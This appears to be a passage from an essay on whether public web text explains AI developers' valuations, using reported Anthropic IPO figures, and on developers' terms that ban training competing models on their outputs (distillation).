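Published valuations of Anthropic vary more. It sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On the first day of trading the price briefly reached $114.99, which put the company above $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $97, above the offer price, yet Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public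 trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a total of only $1.3 trillion. The $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion figures must use different share counts, probably because the lower one leaves out some of Anthropic's several classes of stock. By 1 December the shares traded above $110, which valued the company at about $2 trillion using the larger share count.

Those numbers are hard to explain by the training text. If every bakery in a town uses the same free bread recipe, they all need it, but it makes none of them rich, because a bakery that charged extra for it would lose customers to the others. AI companies likewise all draw on the same public collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, as Williams himself notes. Since that text is free, competition should pass most of its benefit on to customers as better and cheaper answers. If one company is worth more than another, the difference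 has to come from something its rivals lack.

The share price shows this too. Anthropic's stock rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December, which added about half a trillion dollars to its value, although the writing on the internet had not improved that week.

Some of the difference is cash. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public. The share sale raised well over $100 billion more, so perhaps an eighth of a $2 trillion valuation is money that investors recently put in. A tax of half the stock would take half of that money too, though it didn't come from the people whose writing is in the corpus.

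Computing is another part of Anthropic's value. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the company has committed itself to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Chips and electricity are scarce, so a company that has reserved them can serve customers whom a rival must turn away, although the commitments themselves are costs and don't add to its value.

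Staff and private data are harder to price. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. Exceptional employees could explain that, but so could a market that happened to grow faster than the company could hire. Developers also hold records of how people use their models and worked examples they paid experts to write. Both are valuable because rivals can't download them. Users weren't paid for producing the records, so they have their own complaint, but it concerns what they typed into a chatbot, not what they posted on the web.

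The importance of customers is easier to see. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on access to language models through software, nearly twice OpenAI's share, while OpenAI led among consumers. A typical Anthropic customer spent about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Even with all of that, current business doesn't explain most of the price. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, so at $2 trillion investors were paying nearly thirty times a year's revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which makes the price more than 250 times a year's operating profit. Investors wouldn't pay that for a company they expected rivals to match soon, so they must expect enormous growth, lasting market power or both. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a bet on models that help build better models, and reports that the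 company itself says it will lose to its rivals if it can't develop models that do this.

The corpus still has value, because the industry would not exist without it. A defender of the Sanders bill could also argue that early developers have an advantage because they collected their text when the web was open. On this argument, their old copies become more valuable as more sites block crawlers or sell licences, since newcomers can't obtain the same text. To that extent, the shared text adds to the companies' valuations. Public archives such as Common Crawl reduce the advantage, and no published figure shows how large it is.

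A legislature that thinks these valuations rest on market power has a good reason to tax exceptional profits or enforce competition law. That reason would be just as good if every writer had signed a contract.

### Who may learn from the outputs

Developers claim some control over how others use their models' answers, which bears directly on the commons. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms of use gave users whatever rights the company had in a chatbot's answers but forbade them to use the answers to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms had a similar ban. The bans target distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to another company's model and trains its own on the replies. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of doing it through thousands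 of fraudulent accounts.

Critics objected to the developers' complaints because these companies had trained on other people's work without asking. The developers' best answer is that their customers signed a contract. They need the contract because in the United States the bread paragraph probably has no author, and therefore no copyright to enforce. But the contract binds only the person who opened the account. If she posts the paragraph on her bakery's website and a rival developer's crawler copies it, the rival isn't bound by her agreement.

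But many websites also have terms that restrict crawling. A crawler that never clicked "I agree" may not be legally bound by them, whereas an account holder is. This legal difference is real, but it does less to show that the developers behaved well, because it protects only people who could put a login in front of their text, and the forum baker couldn't.

Developers can also argue that distillation is worse than ordinary training because the copy competes with the original. A rival that has spent nothing on raters or expert answers can sell nearly the same service for less, and developers may then stop spending on them. This is a sensible economic argument, and it is the same one that novelists make about market dilution and publishers make about chatbots that summarise the news. A developer that objects to distillation because it loses customers can't easily maintain that anyone may learn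 from a newspaper's published words even when the newspaper loses customers as a result.

The bans on learning from outputs come closer to enclosure than training does, because training leaves the original text open to everyone, while the bans restrict how people can use what the model writes. Williams describes the GNU General Public License, which programmers devised for a similar problem. It lets anyone use and change a program, as long as they release their changed versions on the same terms. A legislature could apply the same principle by making such a ban unenforceable when the developer had trained on public text without permission. That would give the public no dividend, and it would weaken developers' reasons to pay for good post-training. But it would apply only to companies that had used other people's writing without asking, and nobody would have to calculate what the writing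 was worth.
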